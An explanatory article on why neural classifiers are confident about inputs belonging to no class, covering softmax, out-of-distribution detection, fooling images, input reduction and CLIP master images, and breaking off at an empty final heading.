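# Why neural classifiers are confident about inputs that belong to no class

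## What a classifier's confidence is

A neural classifier is a network of simple numerical units that sorts inputs, such as photographs or scanned digits, into a fixed list of classes and outputs a probability for each class. These probabilities can be very high for inputs that belong to none of the classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, until it misread fewer than 2% of the test digits. Then they fed it images of static, in which every pixel is a random draw from a bell curve. The network assigned each image to a digit, with an average probability of 91%.

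The network had to choose a digit because it has ten outputs, one per digit, whose probabilities must sum to one, and none of them means "not a digit". This doesn't explain the 91%, since ten equal probabilities of 10% would also sum to one and would be the sensible output for static. The choice of digit is also uneven. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) ran a similar test on another kind of network. Among the static images that received more than 50% for some digit, 45.3% were classified as a 5 and none as an 8.

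A classifier's confidence is the largest of the probabilities it outputs, and other systems may act on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic system that should hand the patient over to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both systems need confidence to fall on inputs that the network cannot judge. If it stays high, the car relies less on its other sensors and the patient is not handed over to a doctor.

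### From logits to confidence

The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* gives the example of sorting four-pixel images into three classes. Each class has four weights, one per pixel, and a constant. Its logit is the weighted sum of the pixels plus that constant. The last layer of a deep network computes the same kind of sum, but on features that the earlier layers have computed rather than on raw pixels.

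A function called the softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

A classifier for cats, dogs and horses might give a picture logits of 2, 1 and 0, respectively. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for horse. The label is "cat" and the confidence is 66.5%. The other rows of the table show what happens when the logits change.

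| Change | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Softmax output | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 66.5% |
| add 100 | 102, 101, 100 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 66.5% |
| multiply by 3 | 6, 3, 0 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 | 95.0% |
| multiply by ½ | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 50.6% |

Adding 100 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. Dividing the formula through by its largest exponential gives the confidence as 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes), where each gap is the top logit minus another logit. Logits of −98, −99 and −100 therefore also give 66.5%, although every class has a very low score. If the overall level of the logits indicated that the picture resembles nothing in the training data, the softmax would discard that information.

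Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change their order, so the label stays "cat". But it widens or narrows the gaps between them, which changes the confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the frequency of high confidence partly to the softmax's exponential, which grows so fast that small additions to a logit can change the probabilities a great deal. In a ten-class problem, a logit that exceeds each of the other nine by 5 gives a confidence of 94%.

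### The likelihood loss

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the likelihood loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. For one labelled example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss on a training set is the average over its examples. If the picture above shows a cat, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give a loss of −ln 0.665 = 0.41. If it shows a horse, the loss is −ln 0.090 = 2.41. Tripling the logits to 6, 3 and 0 lowers the loss to 0.05 for the cat and raises it to 6.05 for the horse, so extra confidence reduces the average loss only if the predicted class is correct often enough.

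How often is enough? Suppose that a certain scrawl turns up repeatedly, and that its writers meant a 1 in 70% of cases and a 7 in the other 30%. A classifier that gives probability q to "1" and 1 − q to "7" has an expected loss on this scrawl of

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The expected loss is 0.76 at q = 0.9, 0.69 at q = 0.5, and 0.61 at q = 0.7. The last is the minimum, since the derivative, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at 0.7. The same holds for any number of classes. If π_k is the true probability of class k for an input and q_k is the classifier's, the expected loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the sum of π_k ln(π_k/q_k), which is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. The loss over a whole distribution is the average of these expected losses, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. If a classifier could output any probabilities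 at each input, regardless of its outputs elsewhere, it would minimize this average by matching the true conditional probabilities of the labels wherever inputs occur. Guo and colleagues cite this as a standard result.

This result is about the whole distribution, but a real network trains on a finite sample. Whether the network's 80% predictions are right 80% of the time is a separate question of calibration, which is usually measured with the expected calibration error.

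More importantly for static, inputs that never occur have no weight in the expected loss. Suppose two classifiers give the same outputs on every digit, but on static one gives 10% to each class and the other gives 99% to "5". Their expected losses are equal. The process that produced MNIST never paired static with a label, so the conditional probability of a label given static is undefined, and there is no true value that the 99% could differ from.

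### ReLU and RBF units

A network's output on static therefore depends on the kind of function it computes and on how the weights it learned from digits happen to act on other inputs. Two kinds of unit behave very differently on such inputs.

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, takes a weighted sum t of its inputs and outputs max(0, t). A sum of −3 gives 0 and a sum of 300 gives 300, with no upper limit on the output. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes what this means for a whole network. As long as the same units stay at zero and the same units stay active, the network is a chain of weighted sums, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When a unit switches on or off, the slopes change. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions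 and is linear within each, which is why it is called "piecewise linear".

A radial basis function (RBF) unit stores a point, called its centre, and outputs exp(−γd²), where d is the distance from the input to the centre and γ sets how fast the output falls with distance. With γ = 1, the output is 1 at the centre, 0.37 at distance 1 and about 0.0001 at distance 3. In the RBF network that Hein and colleagues analyse, the training examples are the centres and each logit is a weighted sum of the unit outputs. Far from all the centres, every unit's output is close to zero, so every logit is too, and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of roughly 1/K, which is what one would want from a digit classifier shown static.

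But RBF units generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues note that RBF units are not invariant to any significant transformation of the input, so shifting a 7 a few pixels to the right can move it far from the centre it should match. They describe the choice between linear and RBF units as a trade-off between precision and recall. Because an RBF unit responds only near one point, it misses many inputs it should recognise, while a linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction, including unfamiliar inputs.

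### Out-of-distribution inputs

Static is an extreme example of an out-of-distribution input, one that the process behind the training data would never or almost never produce. An unusual input is not necessarily out-of-distribution. A badly drawn 7 may look like few others, but it comes from the same writers as the rest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes looking for outliers from looking for inputs that come from a different distribution.

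Whether an input is out of distribution depends on the training set. A photograph of an airplane is out of distribution for a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, but not for one trained on vehicles. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the in-distribution domain as every input drawn from the same distribution as the training set, and a perfect detector as one that outputs 0 inside that domain and 1 outside it. By this definition, whether a network classifies an input correctly has no effect on whether the input is in distribution.

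Whether an input counts as out of distribution also depends on what the classifier is for. If a classifier trained on handwritten digits receives a typed 7, the correct label is still on its list. Li and colleagues class this as covariate shift. The airplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs is a semantic shift, because its class is missing from the training set and no available label is correct. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reserve the term "out of distribution" for new classes when discussing most image classifiers, because users expect these classifiers to cope with a new style of image. For high-risk uses such as medical images, they accept a much stricter reading, on which the classifier should decline anything that deviates from its training data.

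Farquhar and Gal (2022) argue in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* that researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" ambiguously, and warn that people may mistake progress on one kind of shift for progress on all of them. They distinguish four kinds of out-of-distribution data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

Even when the meaning of "out-of-distribution" is clear, researchers can misjudge which inputs qualify. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a dataset of document images in categories such as letter, budget and resume. It examines studies that tested classifiers on supposedly out-of-distribution documents, including receipts and business cards. But the dataset's budget category already contains receipts, and its resume category contains business cards. The dataset's creators had published no definitions of the categories, so the later researchers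 could not have known this. A classifier that confidently labelled a receipt "budget" would have been right, but the test would have treated its confidence as a mistake.

There is no such dispute about static, because a digit classifier should not accept it as a digit for any purpose. Much the same is true of fooling images, which are meaningless patterns that researchers find by searching for inputs the classifier labels with high confidence.

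### Mean confidence and AUROC

Mean confidence is the average of a classifier's confidence over a set of inputs. If three images of static receive 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, the mean is 0.80. A low mean is good on out-of-distribution inputs, but the lowest possible value depends on the number of classes, because the largest of K probabilities cannot be smaller than 1/K. A mean of 0.55 is close to the minimum for two classes but very high for a hundred.

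The other common measure is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each point on this curve belongs to one threshold, and shows what share of the familiar inputs and what share of the out-of-distribution inputs score above it. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen out-of-distribution one. The score is often the classifier's confidence. Suppose two real digits receive confidences of 0.99 and 0.80, and two images of static receive 0.90 and 0.60. The digit has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a digit and a static image, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that the out-of-distribution inputs tend to get the higher confidence.

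The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the classifier is very confident about static. If every real digit received 0.99 and every static image 0.98, the AUROC would be a perfect 1. In the experiment at the start of this section, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 between MNIST digits and static, although the static had a mean confidence of 91%, because most of the digits scored higher still. A high enough threshold could have filtered out much of the static, even though it would have been a serious mistake to read the 91% as a probability of being right.

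The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common out-of-distribution inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that it is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. If one input in a thousand is out of distribution, a threshold that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the in-distribution inputs raises about fifty false alarms for every out-of-distribution input it catches.

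## Rubbish examples and how they were found

Static is what Goodfellow and colleagues call a rubbish class example, a degenerate input that a human would place in none of the classifier's categories. The definition depends only on the human's judgment, so static is rubbish for a digit classifier whether the classifier is 91% or 10% confident. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) reserves the term for inputs that also receive high confidence. That narrower definition makes every rubbish example a failure, so it can't be used to measure how often a classifier handles rubbish well.

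A classifier that ends in a softmax should give all classes roughly equal probabilities when the input is rubbish. If the classifier instead has a separate yes-or-no output for each class, every output should be close to zero.

An adversarial example is a real input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe an image of an elephant that a network labels correctly until subtle changes make it answer "clock" with high confidence. A human still sees an elephant, so the changed image has a correct label, unlike static, which belongs to no class.

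An ambiguous input, such as the scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, has several plausible labels, whereas static has none.

Finally, the input may be a real object whose class is missing from the classifier's list. *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a linear classifier trained only on the digits 0 and 6, which classifies a 9 as a 6. Unlike static, which belongs to no digit class, the 9 is instantly recognisable to a human, and the classifier could learn to recognise it if someone added that digit to its classes and training data.

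### Rubbish in digit recognition

The term "rubbish" goes back at least to *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (Bromley and Denker, 1993, *Neural Computation*), where rejection means declining to label an input. A machine that reads handwritten numbers often has to cut them into separate digits first, and a bad cut can leave half a digit, or the end of one joined to the start of the next. The digit classifier then receives a shape that isn't a digit, so this kind of rubbish turned up in ordinary use without anyone searching for it.

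Bromley and Denker's title names one remedy, training on rubbish. Goodfellow and colleagues describe another as the traditional approach, which is to add an output for the rubbish class and hold it constant. Suppose the constant is a logit of 0. The picture with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse is still classified as a cat, at 61% instead of 66.5%. But a picture with logits of −98, −99 and −100, which an ordinary softmax would also call a cat at 66.5%, is now assigned to the rubbish class with near certainty. The constant serves as a fixed reference for the other logits, so it helps only if rubbish produces low ones. If static produces a logit of 10 for "5", the rubbish class gets a probability near zero.

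Some digit-recognition networks of the 1990s had RBF output units, partly to help them reject shapes that weren't characters. Two decades later, a paper from the University of Wyoming and Cornell "re-popularized" the rubbish class in computer vision under the name "fooling images", according to Goodfellow and colleagues.

### The evolutionary search

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a trained network would classify with high confidence. They had hoped to get recognisable pictures. They used two networks. LeNet, a small digit classifier, misread 0.94% of the MNIST test digits. AlexNet, a much larger network, was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its top label was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs, close to the best published result for that design.

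The search imitates natural selection. It keeps an archive of the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks an image from the archive, changes it at random and runs it through the network. If the new image gets a higher probability for any class than the archived image for that class, it replaces that image. A changed version of the best "baseball" can therefore become the best "starfish". The search needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

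Nguyen and colleagues evolved images using two encodings. In the direct encoding, each pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and change independently, so the results look like static. The indirect encoding uses a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Passing the horizontal position through a bell curve makes the picture symmetrical from left to right, and passing the vertical position through a sine wave makes it repeat from top to bottom. A single change to the network can therefore alter the whole image, and the results have stripes, grids and repeated shapes. They knew this encoding could produce recognisable pictures because visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred some by selecting images they liked, and AlexNet's top label for a picture was often related to the name the visitor had given it.

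| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | pattern-generating | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | pattern-generating | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Within 50 generations, every run with the direct encoding had found an unrecognisable image for each of the ten digits that LeNet classified with at least 99.99% confidence. The patterns reached the same confidence in only a few generations. They had more strokes than the static but looked no more like digits. Some features recurred from run to run. Images classified as a 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those classified as a 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half.

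MNIST has only 60,000 training images, and Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet had overfitted to them and that a network trained on far more data might be harder to fool. This was largely true for the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, the search had found no high-confidence image for many of the ImageNet classes, but it had found static for 45 of them that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. The patterns did much better after only 5,000 generations, and many reached 99.99% confidence.

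The evolved patterns' median confidence of 88.11% was higher than AlexNet's median of 60.3% on 50,000 real photographs. It was about the same as the median for photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, which was 86.7%. The median for those it got wrong was 33.7%. A threshold of 60.3% would have rejected half of the real photographs while accepting more than half of the evolved patterns.

The patterns usually contained something related to their labels. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the search only has to produce features that separate a class from the other classes, not the rest of the object. They say such features suffice because these classifiers learn to divide the classes but not which inputs are likely. Many patterns also repeated the same element.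 When the experimenters erased some of the copies, the confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been raising it. A network that had learned the overall structure of a remote control should have been less confident when a pattern had too many rows of buttons.

Dogs and cats were harder to imitate than other classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations based on the many breeds in ImageNet, and both could be true. The first is that AlexNet was trained on more images of dogs and cats than of most other types of object, so it may have overfitted less to them. The second is that a pattern that raises the logit for "Japanese spaniel" will probably raise the one for "Blenheim spaniel" too, and if the two logits are equal, the softmax can't give either class more than 50%. If the second explanation is right, the low confidence doesn't show that the network detected anything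 odd about the image, since nearly all of the probability could still be assigned to dogs.

### Was the evolution necessary?

Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by gradient ascent. This method uses the network's weights to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen class, adjusts all the pixels to raise that probability, and repeats. Starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, they reached 99.99% confidence with images that were again mostly unrecognisable. When they added penalties that kept the images smoother or less extreme, some parts of the objects became visible and the confidence was slightly lower.

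Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that evolutionary search was "overkill". Plain noise fools many networks without any search, and although it tends to fall into a few classes, a single step along the gradient is often enough to move it to another. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, one step gave the chosen class a probability of at least 50% in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the classes. "Airplane" was the hardest class, at 24.7%, but a failed attempt can be repeated with fresh noise. They also concluded that the geometric structure of the evolved images came from the encoding. Images without that structure would have fooled the networks just as well.

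The MNIST results in the table support Goodfellow and colleagues, since static and patterns both reached 99.99%. On ImageNet the encoding made a large difference, and they allow that the elaborate search may be necessary there. But the gap between 21.59% and 88.11% measures how easily each search finds fooling images, and is little evidence of how many exist. Mutating pixels one by one is a slow way to search when an image has nearly 200,000 numbers, whereas gradient ascent on the same pixels easily reached 99.99%.

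### Other networks and ensembles

Fooling images evolved for one network often get the same label from a second, which suggests that they don't depend entirely on the accidents of one network's training. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights, then evolved images for one network in each pair and showed them to the other. The two ImageNet networks, which had 1,000 possible labels, gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images. The two MNIST networks agreed on 46.0%, compared with the 10% expected by chance with ten labels.

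Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 27.3% of the MNIST images and 6.1% of the ImageNet images. The ImageNet figure is low partly because many of those images had not reached 99% on the network they were evolved for. Even so, when the labels matched, the original network was more confident in over 90% of cases, so the images also relied on peculiarities of that network.

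Networks of different designs agreed less. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a deeper network with a lower error rate, to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet gave the same label as AlexNet to 17.3% of the images evolved for AlexNet. Both rates are far above the 0.1% that random labels would give, but about four in five fooling images still got a different label from the other network.

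Averaging the probabilities of several networks doesn't reliably catch fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (a slight variant of AlexNet), this time using the average to guide the search, so that it worked against all three networks at once. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images for 231 of the 1,000 classes with an average confidence of at least 90%, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. For an average of 90%, each network must have given the class at least 70%, so these images fooled all three. The search was harder than with a single network, where the median was 88.11%, although the single-network search had also run for 1,000 more generations. Retraining the digit network on fooling images didn't stop the search from finding new ones either.

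### What people see in fooling images

All of this assumes that the images are rubbish. Nguyen and colleagues call them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but note that people can begin to see the reason for many of the labels once told what they are. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told subjects that a machine had labelled each picture, sometimes with surprising answers, and asked them to guess the label.

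In the first experiment, 185 subjects saw 48 of the evolved patterns, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from one of the other patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For 45 of the 48 patterns, most subjects preferred AlexNet's label. Subjects could have done this by colour alone, choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob, so the second experiment had them choose between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for the golden blob. Subjects still picked AlexNet's first choice more often than chance on 71% of the patterns.

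Two further experiments offered all 48 labels at once. In one, subjects guessed the machine's answer as before, and in the other they answered the question "What is this?" In each, about nine in ten subjects matched AlexNet more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone then tested directly encoded images, which look like static. Subjects saw eight of these together, along with five photographs of, say, robins, and had to pick the image that AlexNet had called a robin. They identified each of the eight images more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone remark that on very close inspection one may notice a small object in these images, often near the centre.

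Zhou and Firestone doubt that their subjects truly recognised most of the images, and think it unlikely that anyone could have named the classes without some idea of the options. They distinguish between looking like something and looking as if it is that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anybody taking it for one. A classifier with a fixed list of classes has to pick whichever label fits best, so its output can't show the difference. Buckner (2020) adds in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that we should perhaps have expected this, because nobody designed or trained these networks to tell the two apart.

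Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement between people and AlexNet. With 48 images and 48 labels, a subject who guesses at random will match AlexNet about once. Zhou and Firestone counted subjects as agreeing with AlexNet if they had two or more matches, and also counted half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of subjects guessing at random would agree with AlexNet by that rule. None of the 335 subjects in the two experiments matched AlexNet on half of the images. The average subject matched it on about 10%, compared with 2% by chance.

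Even this 10% came mostly from a minority of the images. One pattern that AlexNet called a chain-link fence looked like one, so a human would not have called it rubbish. Subjects agreed with AlexNet no more often than chance on 21 of the 48 patterns in the guessing task. AlexNet's label came ninth or tenth on average in the subjects' order of preference.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In the first, they took ten of the patterns and replaced the random alternatives with labels that shared an obvious feature with the image. For example, AlexNet had classified a pattern containing a bright orange curve as a volcano, and subjects chose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Agreement over the ten patterns fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, where guessing gives 25%. The experimenters made the test hard on purpose, choosing labels by eye that would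 tempt subjects. But AlexNet had assigned "volcano" more than 99% confidence with the same three alternatives among its 999.

Agreement also depended on the kind of fooling image. Given ten labels, subjects agreed with the network on about 26% of the images made for ImageNet classifiers and were close to chance on those made for MNIST. On the MNIST static, their agreement was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Dujmović and colleagues also used a gradient method to make new static for AlexNet and for ResNet-18, a later design. Subjects saw three of these images at a time and picked the one they thought the network had assigned to a given class. They did no better than guessing, and no image scored significantly above chance.

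The last experiment used 20 images that had fooled at least nine of ten networks, most of them newer than AlexNet. When the alternative answers were tempting, subjects agreed with the networks slightly less often than they would have by chance. People might be expected to agree more often if the networks had all found something that was really in the images.

Zhou and Firestone suggested that a group of people might look as confident as a network if their choices were treated as votes and put through a softmax. That is true in a sense, because multiplying the logits by a large enough number turns any lead into near certainty. But the group would then be confident of whichever label got the most votes. In the experiments with all 48 labels, the most popular label differed from the network's for at least three-quarters of the images.

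A few of Nguyen and colleagues' patterns are crude pictures of their class, and many others share a colour or a shape with it. A shared colour or shape would justify ranking that class above a random one, but not a confidence of 99%. There is no sign that people can see anything relevant in the MNIST static or the gradient-made static. These are the clearest cases of rubbish, and the networks were just as confident about them.

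### Rubbish made by removal

A search can also start from a valid input and remove parts of it, as Feng and colleagues did with text. Their method, input reduction, estimates how much the model's confidence in its answer would fall without each word, removes the word that matters least, and repeats as long as the answer stays the same. They kept several candidate reductions at each step to find the shortest version. Intuitively, the remaining words should be the important ones.

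The reduced inputs were mostly nonsense. One model answered questions about a short passage on Nikola Tesla, who had used John Jacob Astor's money for his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. On average, input reduction shortened both questions about passages and questions about images to 2.3 words.

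In one example, the passage said where two American football teams had practised before the Super Bowl, and the question was where the Broncos had practised. The method removed "Broncos" first, after which no human could tell which team the question was about. The model's confidence stayed at about 0.9 as more words were removed, down to "Where did practice Super?", and fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 when "Where" was removed too.

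Feng and colleagues used crowd workers to check whether the reduced inputs were really rubbish, with 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. The tasks were answering questions about passages, answering questions about images, and judging whether a first sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a second. For the sentence pairs, they shortened only the second sentence.

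| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| questions about a passage | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| questions about an image | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| sentence pairs: entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| sentence pairs: contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| sentence pairs: neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for passages, where they measure overlap with the correct answer. Another group of workers compared each reduced input with a version of the same length made by removing words at random, and on the whole had no clear preference. Human scores fell sharply in three of the rows. In the other two, people still scored far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, although they could have got the same scores by habitually answering "contradiction" or "neutral" when in doubt.

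These inputs differ from rubbish such as static because only part of each one is missing. The model with the one-word question still had the whole passage about Tesla. Another model received a photograph of a flower with the question "flower?" and answered "yellow" with a confidence of 0.82. That answer is a reasonable guess at what someone might want to know. Each reduced input also keeps its correct answer, since Feng and colleagues know the original question. The models should have become less certain as they lost words, but on average their confidence fell little or not at all.

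*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports a similar result for photographs. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 made confident predictions with 95% of the image masked. This left about 50 of the 1,024 pixels, scattered in ways that meant nothing to a human. The remaining pixels came unaltered from the photograph, unlike the pixels in adversarial examples and evolved patterns.

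Surprisingly, this confidence may be justified. Pixel subsets of this kind are valid statistical patterns in the benchmark, and they are sufficient for high accuracy on the test set. On ImageNet, pixels from the border of the photograph were enough to train and test a classifier, perhaps because certain objects tend to appear against certain backgrounds. A network that is 95% confident about 50 scattered pixels could therefore be right 95% of the time on photographs from the same collection. A person would call such an input rubbish, but the label could still be correct, unlike with static, which has no correct label. Overinterpretation is a danger on photographs from other sources, where the borders no longer go with the objects.

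### One image for many captions

The networks described so far choose from a fixed list of classes. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, instead compares images with captions. It turns each into a vector, or list of numbers, and scores the pair by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A score of 1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 would mean that the image and caption are unrelated. In practice, even a photograph and its correct caption score only about 0.3.

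Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, reasoned that if no real picture scores much above 0.3, an image unlike any real picture might. They searched for a single image that fits a whole list of captions, at each step improving the score of the caption that fit worst. The name CLIPMasterPrints recalls earlier work on synthetic fingerprints that each match many people's fingers.

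CLIP gave ten famous paintings scores between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. An unrecognisable image found by following the gradient scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles, so CLIP would have ranked it above the Mona Lisa as a match for "Mona Lisa". Plain noise scored no more than 0.18 with any title, so finding such an image required a search in this case. A second search, like Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search, needed only the model's scores. Its image also scored higher than all ten paintings, though by a smaller margin.

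The same method worked on ImageNet. One unrecognisable image, made to fit 25 class names, scored higher than 99.92% of the real test photographs from those classes. It also outscored an average of 87.3% of the photographs in the 975 classes that the search had not targeted. Freiberger and colleagues think this is because many ImageNet classes are related in meaning, so an image that fits one breed of dog also fits others.

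These scores are not softmax probabilities. A softmax over the ten titles would depend only on the gaps between their scores. The real Mona Lisa scores 0.32 with its own title and at most 0.19 with the other nine, a gap of at least 0.13, while the gaps between the fooling image's ten scores are only about 0.01. A softmax would therefore favor one title much less strongly for the fooling image than for the painting. The failure appears when CLIP ranks many images for one caption, as an image search does. Someone who added one such image to a database could put it at the top of the results for a wide range of searches.

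Freiberger and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and caption representations towards each other to test whether the low scores of real pairs were the cause. After the shift, the image that had beaten 99.92% of the photographs beat only 3.2%. But a new search on the shifted model found an image that beat 63.2%.

A third method, which starts from an existing picture and limits how far each pixel may change, also fooled BLIP and SigLIP, two more recent models of the same type. The newer models therefore have a similar weakness, but the altered images still look like ordinary pictures with some odd texture, so they are closer to adversarial examples than to rubbish.

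## Whether a model of the inputs would solve the problem

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for fooling images begins with what a classifier learns. LeNet and AlexNet are discriminative models, meaning that they learn p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. They don't learn p(x), which describes how probable the input itself is. A generative model learns the joint distribution p(x, y), from which both p(y|x) and p(x) follow. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

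1. The classifier learns p(y|x) but not p(x).
2. The likelihood loss constrains p(y|x) only where training inputs fall.
3. Everywhere else, the output is extrapolation. The network divides the whole input space among its classes, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that the training examples occupy. An image deep inside that region may get high confidence without resembling any of the examples.
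4. A model of p(x) would give such an image a low value, and the system could then discount the classifier's confidence.

Step 1 is true by construction, and step 2 holds because the loss gives no weight to inputs that never occur. Step 3 has some support, since two networks trained on the same digit images labelled more than half of the fooling images differently. Step 4 was a conjecture that Nguyen and colleagues couldn't test, because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to images as large as ImageNet's.

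A generative classifier gives p(x) as well as p(y|x). It models how the inputs of each class are distributed, p(x|y), multiplies this by the frequency of the class, and uses the logarithm of the product as the logit. The softmax of these logits is exactly p(y|x), and the sum in its denominator is p(x). Suppose a picture gets logits of −2,000 for cat, −2,005 for dog and −2,010 for horse, when photographs of cats usually get about −1,000 for cat. The confidence is still 99.3%, but the low logits mean that the picture is very improbable, which they would not mean in an ordinary classifier. A generative classifier can therefore also be confident about inputs that belong to no class, and protecting against this requires a separate check on p(x).

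### Confidence given that some class is present

Arguably, 99% confidence on static is not an error. The softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes, so its output for 5 is the probability that the image shows a 5, assuming it shows one of the ten digits. Under that assumption, high confidence can be correct even for a very strange input. Suppose two equally common classes produce measurements from bell curves centred at −1 and +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. For a measurement x, the log-odds in favour of the upper class are 2x, so a measurement of 10 has about a two in a billion chance of coming from the lower class. This conditional probability is correct even though 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer centre and both classes are extremely unlikely to produce it.

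This is a fair account of what the softmax computes, but a poor defence of the networks' confidence. The example works because we know both bell curves, whereas nothing in the training data determines whether static is more like a 5 or an 8. People also use confidence as evidence that the object is there. The self-driving car that Guo and colleagues describe has to detect whether there is an obstacle, not just classify which kind it would be if there were one.

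Networks with a separate yes-or-no output for each class don't assume that any class is present, yet one that Goodfellow and colleagues tested gave some digit a probability above 50% on 68% of images of random static. Its outputs, too, were fitted only to images that contained a digit, so they learned to tell a 5 from other digits rather than from images with no digit. This explanation only repeats step 2 of Nguyen and colleagues' argument.

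### A generative network on adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues considered whether generative training might teach a network to tell real data from fake and be confident only about real data. They tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative network that can classify digits without a discriminative classifier on top. It misclassified 0.88% of ordinary MNIST test digits. When they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, in the direction that most increased the network's error, it misclassified 97.5%.

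This result is only indirect evidence about rubbish inputs. The altered images were still legible digits, each with a correct label, and the experiment counted how often the network got that label wrong. It didn't measure whether the network gave the altered digits a lower p(x) than the originals, as step 4 would require. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that being generative is not enough by itself to make a network resistant, but allow that another form of generative training might be enough.

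### The likelihood paradox

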